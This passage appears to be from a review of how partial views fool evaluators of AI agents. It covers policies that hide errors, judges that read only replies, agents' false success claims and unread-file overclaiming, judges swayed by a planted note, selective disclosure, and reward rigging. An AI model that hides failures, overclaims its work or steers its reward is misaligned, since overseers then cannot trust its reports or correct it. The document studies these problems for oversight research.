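|---|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 3 | 0.75 | −2.25 |
| Hide errors | 2.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Show errors and prove success | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The trusting evaluator's answers lead to a policy that hides errors, and the suspicious evaluator's answers lead to one that prints long logs. No level of trust in between leads to the best policy, because showing errors beats hiding them only if a quiet log scores below −4, and beats printing long logs only if that score is above 8.

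### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each trajectory. The overestimation error is the amount by which the observed return exceeds the true return, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Each is 0 otherwise. They average each error over the trajectories a policy produces and compare the policy with a reference, usually the best policy under the true return.

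A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and average observed return are both higher than the reference's. With the trusting evaluator, hiding errors leads to an overestimate of 10.5 in half of all runs, or 5.25 on average, whereas showing errors never leads to an overestimate. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, so a policy that suppresses errors only because such runs scored well in training also meets it.

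A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower than the reference policy's. The suspicious evaluator underestimates a quiet success by 10.5 points. The long log removes this error but lowers the true return by 2 points per success.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these two problems must occur under the following conditions:

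1. The same trajectory always produces the same observation, although different trajectories may produce identical ones.
2. The evaluator follows the Bradley-Terry formula for expected returns, and the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons as if the evaluator had seen everything.
3. The trained policy has the highest possible observed return but not the highest true return, and the reference policy has the highest true return but not the highest observed return.

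The proof rests on an identity that follows from the definitions:

average observed return = average true return + average overestimation − average underestimation

The trained policy has a higher observed return and a lower true return than the reference policy, so its overestimation minus its underestimation must be larger. Either its overestimation has grown or its underestimation has shrunk. Greater overestimation with a higher observed return is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower true return is overjustification.

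The theorem doesn't determine how much return the trained policy loses. A misjudged trajectory doesn't always do harm, since the policy with the highest observed return can still be the best one. The model also assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment, so it doesn't cover agents that tell the evaluator all went well.

### An evaluator who knows the policy

These problems would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the policy behaves. If the policy shows errors, a quiet log can only mean success, so the evaluator would value it at 10. If the policy hides errors, a quiet log means success only half the time, so the evaluator would value it at 2.5. The average observed returns of the two policies would then equal their true values, 3 and 2.5.

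Lang and colleagues show that this holds whenever the evaluator knows the policy, understands the environment and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Mistakes about single runs then cancel out on average. Such an evaluator wouldn't need the log, because they could work out the policy's average return from how the policy behaves. But people compare excerpts because they lack this knowledge, and Lang and colleagues call the case unrealistic.

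Even accurate knowledge of a policy goes out of date during training. Suppose a policy shows its errors, so the evaluator learns that a quiet log means success. The reward model then learns to score quiet logs at 10. If the policy starts hiding its errors, it gets 10 on every run. New clips alone don't correct this because the quiet logs look the same as before, so the evaluator also has to find out that the policy has changed.

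### What the answers leave open

If designers know what the evaluator believes, they can build that belief into the reward model. Instead of treating 5.5 as the return of every run with a quiet log, the model treats it as an average:

0.7 × (return of success) + 0.3 × (return of hidden failure) = 5.5

Returns of 10 and −5 satisfy this equation, but so do returns of 4 and 9. With the second pair, the average return would be 6.5 for hiding errors and 0 for showing them. Comparisons of complete trajectories would distinguish the two pairs, but no number of comparisons of these logs can.

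Lang and colleagues prove that such ambiguity remains when some change to the rewards alters trajectories' returns, other than by adding the same constant to all of them, but leaves the expected return given each observation the same. A learner can't rule out the changed rewards from the evaluators' answers alone, and those rewards may lead to a terrible policy.

Other observations can remove the ambiguity. The evaluator can see from the long log that the installation succeeded, so their answers reveal that a success with a long log is worth 8. If comparisons on other tasks show that a long log lowers the value by 2, a quiet success must be worth 10, and the equation gives −5 for a hidden failure.

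This calculation depends on the designers knowing how often the evaluator trusts a quiet log. Suppose they assume 65% when the true figure is 70%. They would calculate a return of −2.9 for a hidden failure, which is better than the −4 for an open failure, so the policy would learn to hide errors after all. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief lead to small errors in the returns. But here the returns for the two kinds of failure differ by only one point, so an error of five percentage points is enough to reverse their order.

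### Experiments with a simulated evaluator

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on two tiny installation tasks. In the first, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics cards, with errors either shown or hidden. In the second, it installs the programming language Python and can then try to install the NumPy library, which prints nothing on success unless the agent requests a detailed log. They used a program to simulate the evaluator and trained the reward models on the program's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct trajectories.

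| Task and evaluator's belief | Ordinary reward model | Reward model that includes the belief |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success; 50% suspicion of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success; 90% suspicion of a hidden failure | Attempts installation, shows errors | Stops after the driver (best) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success; 90% trust in a quiet log | Stops after Python | Installs NumPy quietly (best) |
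| NumPy, 50% chance of success; 10% trust in a quiet log | Prints a detailed log | Installs NumPy quietly (best) |

The ordinary reward model never led to the best policy. The second row is a strange case of overjustification. The agent should stop after installing the driver, because the next installation has only a 10% chance of success. But the suspicious evaluator would take the resulting log as a sign of a hidden failure, so the agent attempts the installation anyway to show that it isn't hiding one.

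Including the belief led to the best policy in three of the four cases. It didn't in the first row because a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the evaluator's answers don't determine separate values for the two outcomes. The theory predicts the same ambiguity in the second row, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck. These experiments trained reward models, but with a perfectly consistent evaluator whose beliefs the researchers had chosen. They show that the mechanism works as the theory predicts, but they don't measure how often it occurs when people judge real agents.

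### Matching the reward model to the evaluator's view

Giving the reward model only what the evaluator saw prevents it from attributing a judgment to details the evaluator never noticed. But a hidden failure still produces a quiet log, which scores 5.5, so the reward model would predict the evaluator's answers very well and still reward hiding errors.

The reward model also needs everything the evaluator saw, in the same order. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) points out that two histories can end in the same observation but justify different beliefs. For example, the message "done" is more credible after a series of passed tests than after none. A reward model that scores each observation separately has to score "done" the same in both cases.

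They therefore propose to score beliefs instead of observations. A program learns how the environment behaves and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden state after every step. The reward for a step is the average over these probabilities:

reward of belief and action = sum over states of (probability of state × reward of state and action)

The reward model then learns from the comparisons by minimizing the standard Bradley-Terry loss. Zolnouri and Cayci prove a bound on the error in the learned reward that separates its causes. One part of the error shrinks as people make more comparisons. Another part comes from mistakes in the learned model of the environment, which lead to wrong beliefs, and more comparisons don't reduce it.

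The bound requires that mistakes in the beliefs fade faster than new ones arise. The condition is

(1 − κ₁) × (4 − 3κ₂) < 1

κ₁ measures how much the possible next states overlap across different starting states, and κ₂ measures how much the observations from different states overlap. Both lie between 0 and 1. With κ₁ = 0.8 and κ₂ = 0.5, the left side is 0.5 and the bound applies. But a failed installation stays failed and a successful one stays successful, so κ₁ is 0 and the left side is at least 1. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a lasting hidden failure, though the method might still work in that case, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The guarantee also compares beliefs with those of a reasoner who knows the true environment, so it doesn't address evaluators who trust quiet logs too much.

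### Modelling what evaluators believe

Including the evaluator's own belief is closer to the problem, but nobody can list a person's probabilities for every possible run of a real agent. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of a few features, such as "the robot grasped the ball". A trajectory's true return is a weighted sum of the features it really has. The evaluator's judgment uses the same weights but the features the evaluator believes it has:

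true return = sum of (actual strength of feature × weight)

evaluator's score = sum of (believed strength of feature × weight)

If designers know that an evaluator mistakenly believed the robot grasped the ball, they can use the positive feedback as evidence that grasping the ball is good, rather than concluding that it is good to place the gripper in front of it.

The feedback determines the returns if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. Suppose the two features are success and hidden failure. If the evaluator assigns them strengths of 0.7 and 0.3 after seeing a quiet log, the feedback gives one equation for two unknown weights. An inspection report that confirms a success changes the strengths to 1 and 0, which gives a second equation. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the feedback leaves no ambiguity about returns. This holds, for instance, if every mixture of features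 found in real trajectories can be formed by combining the evaluator's beliefs about all the observations.

Designers don't know which features people use either. Lang and Forré prove that a richer model will do if it is complete and can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true belief model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, because researchers can already translate parts of these into concepts that people understand. But a richer model requires more varied observations to be complete. The paper contains no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether a large AI model represents evaluators' mistakes well enough.

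Lang and colleagues also mention two methods that would reduce the need to guess at evaluators' beliefs. Designers could combine many judgments of partial views with a few judgments of full ones, which take more effort, or they could let evaluators question the policy about what they can't see. The second method requires the policy to answer honestly, and how to achieve that remains an open problem.

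### Judges that read only the reply

Some logs of language-model agents run to hundreds of thousands of characters, so evaluators may read only the final reply or a shortened transcript. AI judges do much of this evaluation. Researchers have mostly tested these judges without training a reward model on their verdicts, so the results show what a judge misses but not how a policy would change in response to those verdicts.

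*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) used a simulated customer-support desk to test how much a judge can learn from the reply alone. A script handled each request correctly, and a program then copied the run and inserted one fault. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, with 50 of each of six kinds of fault. Four kinds, including issuing a refund without first checking whether the customer was eligible, left the reply unchanged.

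A small language model with 14 billion parameters read only the request and the reply. On the four kinds of fault that left no trace in the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs, depending on the kind. This share is the judge's recall, and a recall of 76% looks respectable. But the judge couldn't have detected any of these faults, because it received exactly the same text as for the correct run. Mohammadi therefore measured

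paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

Discrimination was 0 on all four kinds of fault. The judge tended to flag certain replies whether or not anything had gone wrong. For instance, it flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, so recall was highest for faults that occurred only in refund cases. When Mohammadi repeated the test with newer software for running the same model, recall on the four kinds fell to between 20% and 26%, and discrimination was still 0.

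The same model did much better when it was given every step and told to check each one. It flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. But 100 correct runs are too few to show that false alarms are rare enough in practice. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, and if only 5% of real runs were faulty, almost half of the model's flags could then be wrong.

The model's instructions mattered as well as what it was shown. When it received every step but had to judge only the reply, its discrimination on the four kinds of fault was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it had to check each step. But the judge that checked each step often missed faults in the reply. For one kind of fault, the program added an invented promise, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription. The judge caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but caught the other three only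 once in 42 cases.

The exact percentages apply to one artificial support desk and a small model, but the zero result holds on average for any judge that sees only the request and the reply, no matter how capable it is. In Lang and colleagues' terms, the faulty run and the correct one have the same observed return. A reward model trained on such verdicts would get no signal to score the eligibility check, so a policy could skip the check without losing reward. Mohammadi tested only judges, so this consequence for training is an inference.

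### Trimming a log to a budget

Showing every step is expensive when logs are long. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, describe LiteTrajEval, a system that trims each log to 50,000 characters before a single AI judge reads it. It works in four steps:

1. Simple rules, which a language model has written in advance from earlier logs, mark each step's output as a warning or an error. All other outputs count as normal.
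2. The program shortens verbose outputs and replaces repeated text with a reference to where it first appeared.
3. If the log is still too long, the program cuts the longest normal outputs first, then the warnings, then the errors. Each category has a minimum length, which is highest for errors.
4. Within an output, the program keeps passages that are relevant to the task and don't repeat each other.

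Phan and colleagues compared LiteTrajEval with AgentRx, which prompts the judge several times about each run. Both used GPT-5-mini as the judge. The runs from general-purpose agents averaged 82,607 characters, and those from retail support averaged 35,870.

| Measure | General agents | Retail support |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs detected, AgentRx | 97.7% | 86.2% |
| Failed runs detected, LiteTrajEval | 97.7% | 89.6% |
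| Failures located within three steps, AgentRx | 45.4% | 59.2% |
| Failures located within three steps, LiteTrajEval | 83.1% | 82.1% |

LiteTrajEval also cost about a sixth as much. The detection rates are weak evidence of accuracy, though, because every run in the test had failed, so a judge that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Mohammadi tested an 8-billion-parameter model that flagged 397 of 400 runs. Its recall was 99%, but it could not tell which runs it should flag.

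The results on locating failures are more informative, because a judge can't identify the right step by flagging every run. But the two systems differ in more than trimming, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trimming. The average retail log was also well within the budget, so only the longer logs needed trimming.

The rules that decide what to cut are the weak point of this kind of trimming. By themselves, they marked a warning or an error in only 56.8% of the failed runs of general agents and 31.0% of those in retail support. In the other failed runs, the step that went wrong counted as normal and was as likely to lose text as a harmless one. Summaries based on an agent's Q-values have a similar problem, because they leave out the dangers that the agent hasn't recognised. Wan and colleagues' judge avoids some of this risk because it can go back to the original screenshots.

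A judge may also need later steps to understand earlier ones. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) measured how an AI judge's ranking of possible actions changed as it saw more of a run. Compared with the ranking based only on what came before, actions moved by an average of 1.95 positions once the judge saw the immediate result, and by 3.30 positions once it saw the full run. In one household task, the judge gave opening a microwave a score of only 0.20, but raised it to 0.76 after seeing the agent heat a mug there and finish the task. A change in ranking isn't always an improvement, but here the later steps showed why the agent had opened the microwave.

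Access to the whole run doesn't guarantee a good verdict either. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave AI judges full trajectories and tools to check the results themselves. They then added a false note saying an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. On some sets of tasks, this reversed up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. In at least two thirds of these reversals for the two Claude judges in the study, the judge checked the results, reached the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note.

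Brown, Pahwa and colleagues found that telling a judge that an error was present influenced it much more than asking it to check for the error. This matters for LiteTrajEval, which also gives its judge hints about suspicious steps. Designers who add such hints would do better to phrase them as questions. Neither study trained a reward model.

### Agents' reports of their own work

Even a trimmed log consists of records made by a program, whereas the final report is written by the agent under judgment. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied how often agents report success after failing. In simulated airline and retail support, nearly half of failed runs ended with a claim of success, such as a message that a refund had gone through when the database contained none. In telecom support, where the simulated user could check the result independently, the figure was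 3%. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the outcome, but telecom is only one setting, and it differs from the other two in other ways as well.

Advani also tested whether AI judges could tell false successes from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no combination of five judges and several sets of instructions scored above 0.65 on the support tasks. Most of the instructions came with the full transcript, so the judges usually had the evidence, but they relied too heavily on confident closing language. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83, even on tasks it hadn't seen in training.

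A newer judge with better instructions can do much more with the same kind of evidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents wrote for real users and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate collection of claims that agents withdrew after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong repository.

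Yang and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra each report together with the agent's full log up to that point. When they asked only whether the report contained unfaithful claims, the model found 60% of them. When they told it to compare each claim with the log, using the common kinds of error as a guide, it found 87% and raised fewer false alarms. As in Mohammadi's experiment, the judge's performance depended on what it was told to check as well as on what it could see.

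False reports can also conceal poor work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on twelve models to review sets of files containing planted defects. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
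|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread but claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |

The agents that admitted gaps missed the most defects, partly because many of these runs came from a task whose defects were especially hard to find. But their users at least knew the review was incomplete. Even if every agent that read all the files reported a complete review, only 47% of the reports claiming a complete review would have been true. The tasks were designed to be hard, so the figure would probably be higher for easier work.

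An evaluator who doesn't know this will tend to prefer a report of a complete review to one that admits a gap, just as the trusting evaluator prefers a log that shows no errors to one that does. If a reward model learns from these preferences, training will favour the false claim. Smyth and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause of what they observed, but they tested finished agents and didn't train any. They also cite OpenAI's explanation that an earlier model, o3, made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

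OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and when they left a file review incomplete, they still claimed full coverage or failed to mention the gap 94% of the time. The tests don't show how they would have behaved without the extra training. But a grader can reward an admission of failure on a task known to be impossible without checking the log, while noticing an unread file in a feasible task requires comparing the report with what the agent opened.

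## Excerpts chosen or foreseen by an interested party

An agent that reports on its own work also decides which parts of that work the reader hears about. This is one of three ways in which the party under judgment can affect what evaluators see:

- The agent picks the excerpts, for instance by choosing which passages or test results to quote.
- The agent's own scores decide which moments count as important, as in summaries based on its Q-values.
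- The selection rule is fixed, but training rewards behaviour that looks good wherever the rule looks.

None of these requires intent. A robot that wrongly rates traffic as harmless leaves road crossings out of its summary by mistake. Training alone produced the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, and it can also produce deceptive inflation.

Picking the best of several policies is enough to produce the effect. Suppose a designer trains 20 versions of a delivery robot, shows evaluators clips of each one on the same street, and keeps the highest-rated one. Across the versions, performance on that street and performance elsewhere each have a standard deviation of 10 points, and their correlation is 0.5. The winner will be about 19 points better than the average version on that street, but only about 9 points better elsewhere. If the correlation is −0.3, perhaps because the caution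 that helps on that street makes a robot slow on others, the winner will be about 6 points worse than average elsewhere.

Planning would matter when the rule for choosing excerpts changes. If evaluators start watching a different street, a policy that adapted to the old one through training should lose its advantage, but a policy that can predict what evaluators will see might adjust at once.

### The best three of ten runs

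Suppose a developer runs a policy ten times and shows an evaluator the three best runs. Each run either succeeds or fails. A good policy succeeds in 90% of runs and a mediocre one in 50%, and the evaluator initially thinks this policy is equally likely to be either. The evaluator sees three successes.

| How the developer chose the runs | Chance of three successes, good policy | Chance of three successes, mediocre policy | Chance that the policy is good |
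|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 73% | 12.5% | 85% |
| Best three of ten | over 99.9% | 94.5% | 51% |

An evaluator who treats the runs as random becomes 85% confident that the policy is good. One who corrects for the selection stays at 51%, because almost any mediocre policy succeeds at least three times in ten. The correction prevents overconfidence, but it can't recover the information that the selection removed.

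If the runs have scores instead, the result can be the opposite. Suppose each score is the policy's true average plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. The best three of ten runs then average 10.7 points above the true average. If the true average is 60, the best three runs will typically score about 75, 70 and 67, and a naive evaluator will estimate the policy's average as 71.

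An evaluator who knows about the selection can subtract 10.7 points from the average of the three best runs. The resulting estimate has a standard error of 4.2 points, compared with 5.8 for the average of three random runs. The evaluator would need five or six random runs to get an estimate this precise. Very high scores are rare under a normal distribution, so the best few of ten runs nearly always lie in a narrow band above the average.

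With another kind of noise, selection makes estimates less precise even when the evaluator corrects for it. Suppose each run earns a basic score, which depends on the policy, plus a random bonus that is usually small but occasionally very large. If the bonus follows an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best estimate of the basic score has a standard error of 3.3 points when the evaluator sees three random runs, and 5.5 points when the evaluator sees the best three of ten.

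### When selection helps an evaluator who expects it

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic sample selection*, work out which kinds of noise lead to which result. They compare n random observations with the n highest of k observations, where the evaluator knows k and corrects for it perfectly. Write F(x) for the probability that the noise is below x, and f(x) for its density. The answer depends on the curve

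log( f(x) / F(x) )

If the curve bends downwards, as it does for normal noise, the evaluator does better as k grows. If it bends upwards and the noise has no upper limit, as with exponential noise, the evaluator does worse. The curve is a straight line for the Gumbel distribution, where F(x) = exp(−exp(−x)). Taking the highest of k observations then only adds log k to the noise. The evaluator subtracts this constant, so selection makes no difference.

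Di Tillio and colleagues also prove that a sender who wants a high rating can do no better than to show the n highest observations, as long as the evaluator gives higher ratings to higher observations. If the noise were normally distributed and k were large enough, an evaluator who saw only the best result would learn the truth almost exactly.

That conclusion depends heavily on what the evaluator knows. If the developer chose the best three runs out of 100 instead of ten, those three would average about 22 points above the true average, and an evaluator who still subtracted 10.7 would rate the policy 11 points too high. The evaluator also has to know how much the scores vary. If an erratic policy averages 55 with a standard deviation of 20, its best three runs out of ten average about 76. Subtracting 10.7 gives about 66, so the policy seems better than a steady one that averages 60. Selecting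 the best runs therefore favours erratic policies unless the evaluator can find out how much their scores vary.

In a 2018 draft, Di Tillio and colleagues relax the assumption that the evaluator knows k. Uncertainty about k generally makes the evaluator worse off, but with normally distributed noise and an equal chance that k is 1 or 2, the evaluator often still does better than with a random observation.

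The draft also considers an evaluator who doesn't expect any selection. Suppose a bad policy averages 50 and a good one 60, both with normal noise and a standard deviation of 10, and the evaluator approves any policy whose single displayed run scores above 55.

| Run shown | Bad policies approved | Good policies rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One random run | 31% | 31% |
| Best of two | 52% | 10% |
| Best of ten | 97.5% | almost 0% |

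When the evaluator sees the better of two runs, one error rate rises by exactly as much as the other falls. If both errors are equally bad and both policies equally likely, the naive evaluator does as well as with a random run. With the best of ten, the evaluator approves nearly everything. A little unnoticed selection may therefore do no harm on average, but an agent that can easily repeat a task has no reason to stop at two attempts.

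Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested a related model in a laboratory. Participants playing researchers selected evidence much as the theory predicts, but those playing evaluators deviated from it significantly. The researchers always gained from being able to select, although in theory the evaluators' suspicion should sometimes have left the researchers worse off. The evaluators gained from selection when they leaned towards approval or were roughly neutral, and lost when they leaned against approval. This is the best evidence here that the theory describes selectors better than it describes evaluators, but the participants judged abstract evidence, not an agent's behaviour.

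### Records that imitate a better policy

In the theory of sample selection, the sender has to show exactly n observations. If a developer could show any number of runs, and the evaluator knew there were ten, hiding some would achieve little. The evaluator would assume the missing runs were bad, so a developer whose missing runs were average would do better to show them. Economists have known since 1981 that this reasoning can lead senders to disclose everything.

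It stops working if the evaluator doesn't know how much evidence there was. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) analyses this case. In its model, the sender can leave out any observations but can't invent any. Senders have different amounts of data, and the datasets are so large that chance doesn't affect their composition.

Suppose a good policy succeeds in 80% of runs and a poor one in 40%. The developer of a poor policy has 100 runs, with 40 successes and 60 failures, and leaves out 50 of the failures. The remaining 40 successes and 10 failures match the complete record of a good policy after 50 runs. An evaluator who thinks the record is equally likely to be a poor policy's edited record or a good policy's complete one must put the chance that the policy is good at 50%.

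Imitating a good policy this way halves the length of the record. A good policy with 100 runs has 80 successes and 20 failures, and the developer of a poor policy would need 200 runs to match it. Gao proves more generally that, in the equilibrium that is best for the evaluator, selective disclosure helps senders who have a lot of data and a poor result, at the expense of senders who have little data and a good result. The evaluator is still suspicious of the second group, even though they disclose everything.

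As the evaluator becomes certain how much data there is, the outcome approaches what it would be with full information. Someone judging an AI agent therefore benefits from knowing how many attempts the agent made, even without seeing them all.

Unlike Gao's evaluator, who draws the right conclusion from every record, the receiver in Cao and Sun's *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) averages whatever observations are shown. Two advocates each choose what to show from a large pool of genuine observations. One wants a high average and the other a low one. In both pools, a fifth of the observations are 9 and the rest are 4, so the true average is 5. If one advocate shows only 9s and the other shows an equal number of 4s, the receiver's average is 6.5.

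A display can thus be balanced between two sides and still mislead. In Cao and Sun's model, the error comes from letting each advocate fill all its space with favourable observations. If each observation's weight is fixed in advance, and an advocate who withholds an observation forfeits that observation's weight, the rare 9s keep their small share and the average returns to 5.

Cao and Sun assume the averaging rule rather than deriving it from how people behave. They cite two experimental papers in which receivers were not sceptical enough, but point out that too little scepticism is a weaker finding than none at all. Real evaluators probably fall between Gao's receiver and Cao and Sun's, since people tend to neglect missing evidence even after a reminder.

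### Influencing what the reward model learns

When judgments train a reward model, selection can also change the goal the agent pursues. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while maximising it. In its main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The child can easily get a reward of 10 with the banker goal but only 1 with the doctor goal.

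They call a learning process uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function, so that the agent's actions can only reveal it. In that case,

P(reward function | history) = sum over environments of P(reward function | environment) × P(environment | history)

The history of actions and observations appears on the right only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

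A weaker condition concerns averages. A process is unriggable if the expected reward function, averaged over everything that could happen, is the same for every policy the agent might follow. Otherwise it is riggable. What the parents would say determines which case applies:

| Parents' answers | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| Always agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Only reveals the answer | Uninfluenceable |
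| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Changes the answer if they disagree, but not the average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Determines the career | Riggable |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the program can change its goal from winning to losing. Its goal is still equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program changes its goal.

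Riggable processes can make an agent accept a sure loss. In the last row of the table, suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 point whichever career the child adopts. Asking the father would then be better by the standards of either goal. But the child asks the mother, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father yields 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that some version of this problem exists for every riggable process, although it may appear only after relabelling the reward functions. It never occurs with an unriggable process.

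They also trained agents in a small grid world with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q-values by trial and error. The agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope, and each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The researchers took the mother's answer as the correct goal.

In one test, both parents would have said "doctor". Until the agent asked, its reward was an equal mixture of the two goals, so collecting the money seemed worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking would have reduced that value, so the agent learned not to ask and went straight for the money. This was worth −0.1 under the correct goal, while fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

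In another test, the mother always said "banker". The agent still learned to walk over and ask her before collecting the money, and earned 9.5 instead of 9.9. These agents had only 36 possible states, so optimisation alone produced both the avoided question and the pointless one, without any model of what the parents were thinking.

An agent trained on comparisons of its own clips also affects what the reward model learns, because evaluators never judge situations that its policy never enters. Whether training encourages the agent to avoid certain situations for this reason depends on what it maximises. In the 2017 method, each update raises the score given by the current reward model, and the agent gets no direct credit for making later answers more favourable. The agents that Armstrong and colleagues analyse do get such credit, because their final reward function also scores the actions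 that led to it. The theorems therefore prove that the incentive exists for one kind of agent. The claim that large models trained in repeated rounds of feedback would behave similarly is a conjecture.

Removing the incentive entirely would also limit what designers can learn from feedback. Armstrong and colleagues argue that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To make it uninfluenceable, designers would have to decide in advance much of what they hoped to learn.

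### References collected by the model being rated

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages and write answers based on them. Raters then compared pairs of answers, each shown with the passages the model had collected, so the model being judged chose the evidence that its raters saw.

The researchers wanted to spare raters the work of investigating each question. Raters can more easily check whether a passage supports a claim than whether the claim is true, and they are more likely to agree about whether it is supported. The researchers trained the reward models on around 16,000 comparisons. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest.

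People preferred these answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. The researchers removed all references and hired new raters for the second comparison, so an impressive list of sources can't explain that result.

But Nakano and colleagues warn that the procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if they don't fairly represent the evidence. OpenAI's announcement went further and predicted that a sufficiently capable model would do this. Keeping the best of 64 answers can have the same effect even if the model collects passages with no regard for raters, because the reward model would pick the answer whose passages looked most convincing.

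Both the paper and the announcement mention early signs of cherry-picking. According to the paper, the model tended to accept the assumptions built into a question. That is weak evidence, because the model might have inherited the habit from GPT-3. A stronger test would have compared answers from a model trained with references it chose itself and answers from a model trained with references someone else chose. The set-up gives the model an incentive to cherry-pick, but WebGPT doesn't show how much that incentive changed the model's behaviour.

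Later studies measured how citations affect people's votes. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who asked a question and compared answers from two AI systems with web search. They added features of the answers, such as the number of citations, to the Bradley-Terry formula. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one ahead by one unit on the normalised citation scale had about a 55% chance of winning.

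For roughly 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). Either coefficient corresponds to a rise in the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. These are correlations, and answers with more citations may have been better in other ways. Miroyan and colleagues call for controlled experiments.

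The pattern isn't universal. *SciArena* (2025) collected votes on answers to questions about scientific literature and found that the number of citations had a smaller effect. Its users clearly preferred relevant citations that supported the attached claim. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analysed votes from SciArena and another collection, ResearchQA. In both, people preferred more diverse citations but fewer in total. In ResearchQA, they also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the list of references.

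Raters can see a mismatch with the reference list without opening any source. They have to read a real page to notice that it doesn't support a claim, and they have to know what else the model could have cited to notice that the page is unrepresentative. Even the careful voters in SciArena might therefore miss the kind of selection that worried Nakano and colleagues.

A reward model trained on votes like those in Search Arena would probably learn to reward irrelevant citations, and training a policy on that reward would favour adding them. But all three studies analysed votes on finished systems, so they measured how raters respond but not how far a policy would learn to exploit those responses.

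## Selection rules that resist a strategic policy

A policy is strategic if training or planning makes its behaviour depend on what evaluators are likely to see. A selection rule is robust if evaluators' judgments stay accurate even when such a policy knows the rule or has adapted to it through training.

### Random draws from finished runs

The simplest robust rule is to record every run, wait until the runs are over, and then draw excerpts at random. By then the policy can't change what it did, so knowing the rule doesn't help it. If a share p of all excerpts shows a failure and evaluators watch n of them, the chance that they see at least one failure is

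1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of excerpts show a failure, evaluators who watch 200 randomly chosen excerpts have an 87% chance of seeing at least one. If only 0.01% do, the chance falls to 2%, and evaluators would have to watch about 30,000 excerpts to raise it to 95%. If they watch 200 excerpts and see no failure, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 1.5%.

The formula doesn't depend on where failures happen, so a policy can't improve its chances of avoiding detection by failing only in unusual places. It has to fail less often. But the formula doesn't account for severity either, so evaluators will usually miss a rare failure even if it is catastrophic.

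Drawing from recordings matters because a policy may behave differently when it can tell that someone is watching live. A program outside the agent's control also has to make the recordings, and evaluators have to recognise the failures in them. If they recognise only half, the 87% falls to 63%. More draws won't reveal a failure that leaves no trace in the excerpt, such as the hidden installation error.

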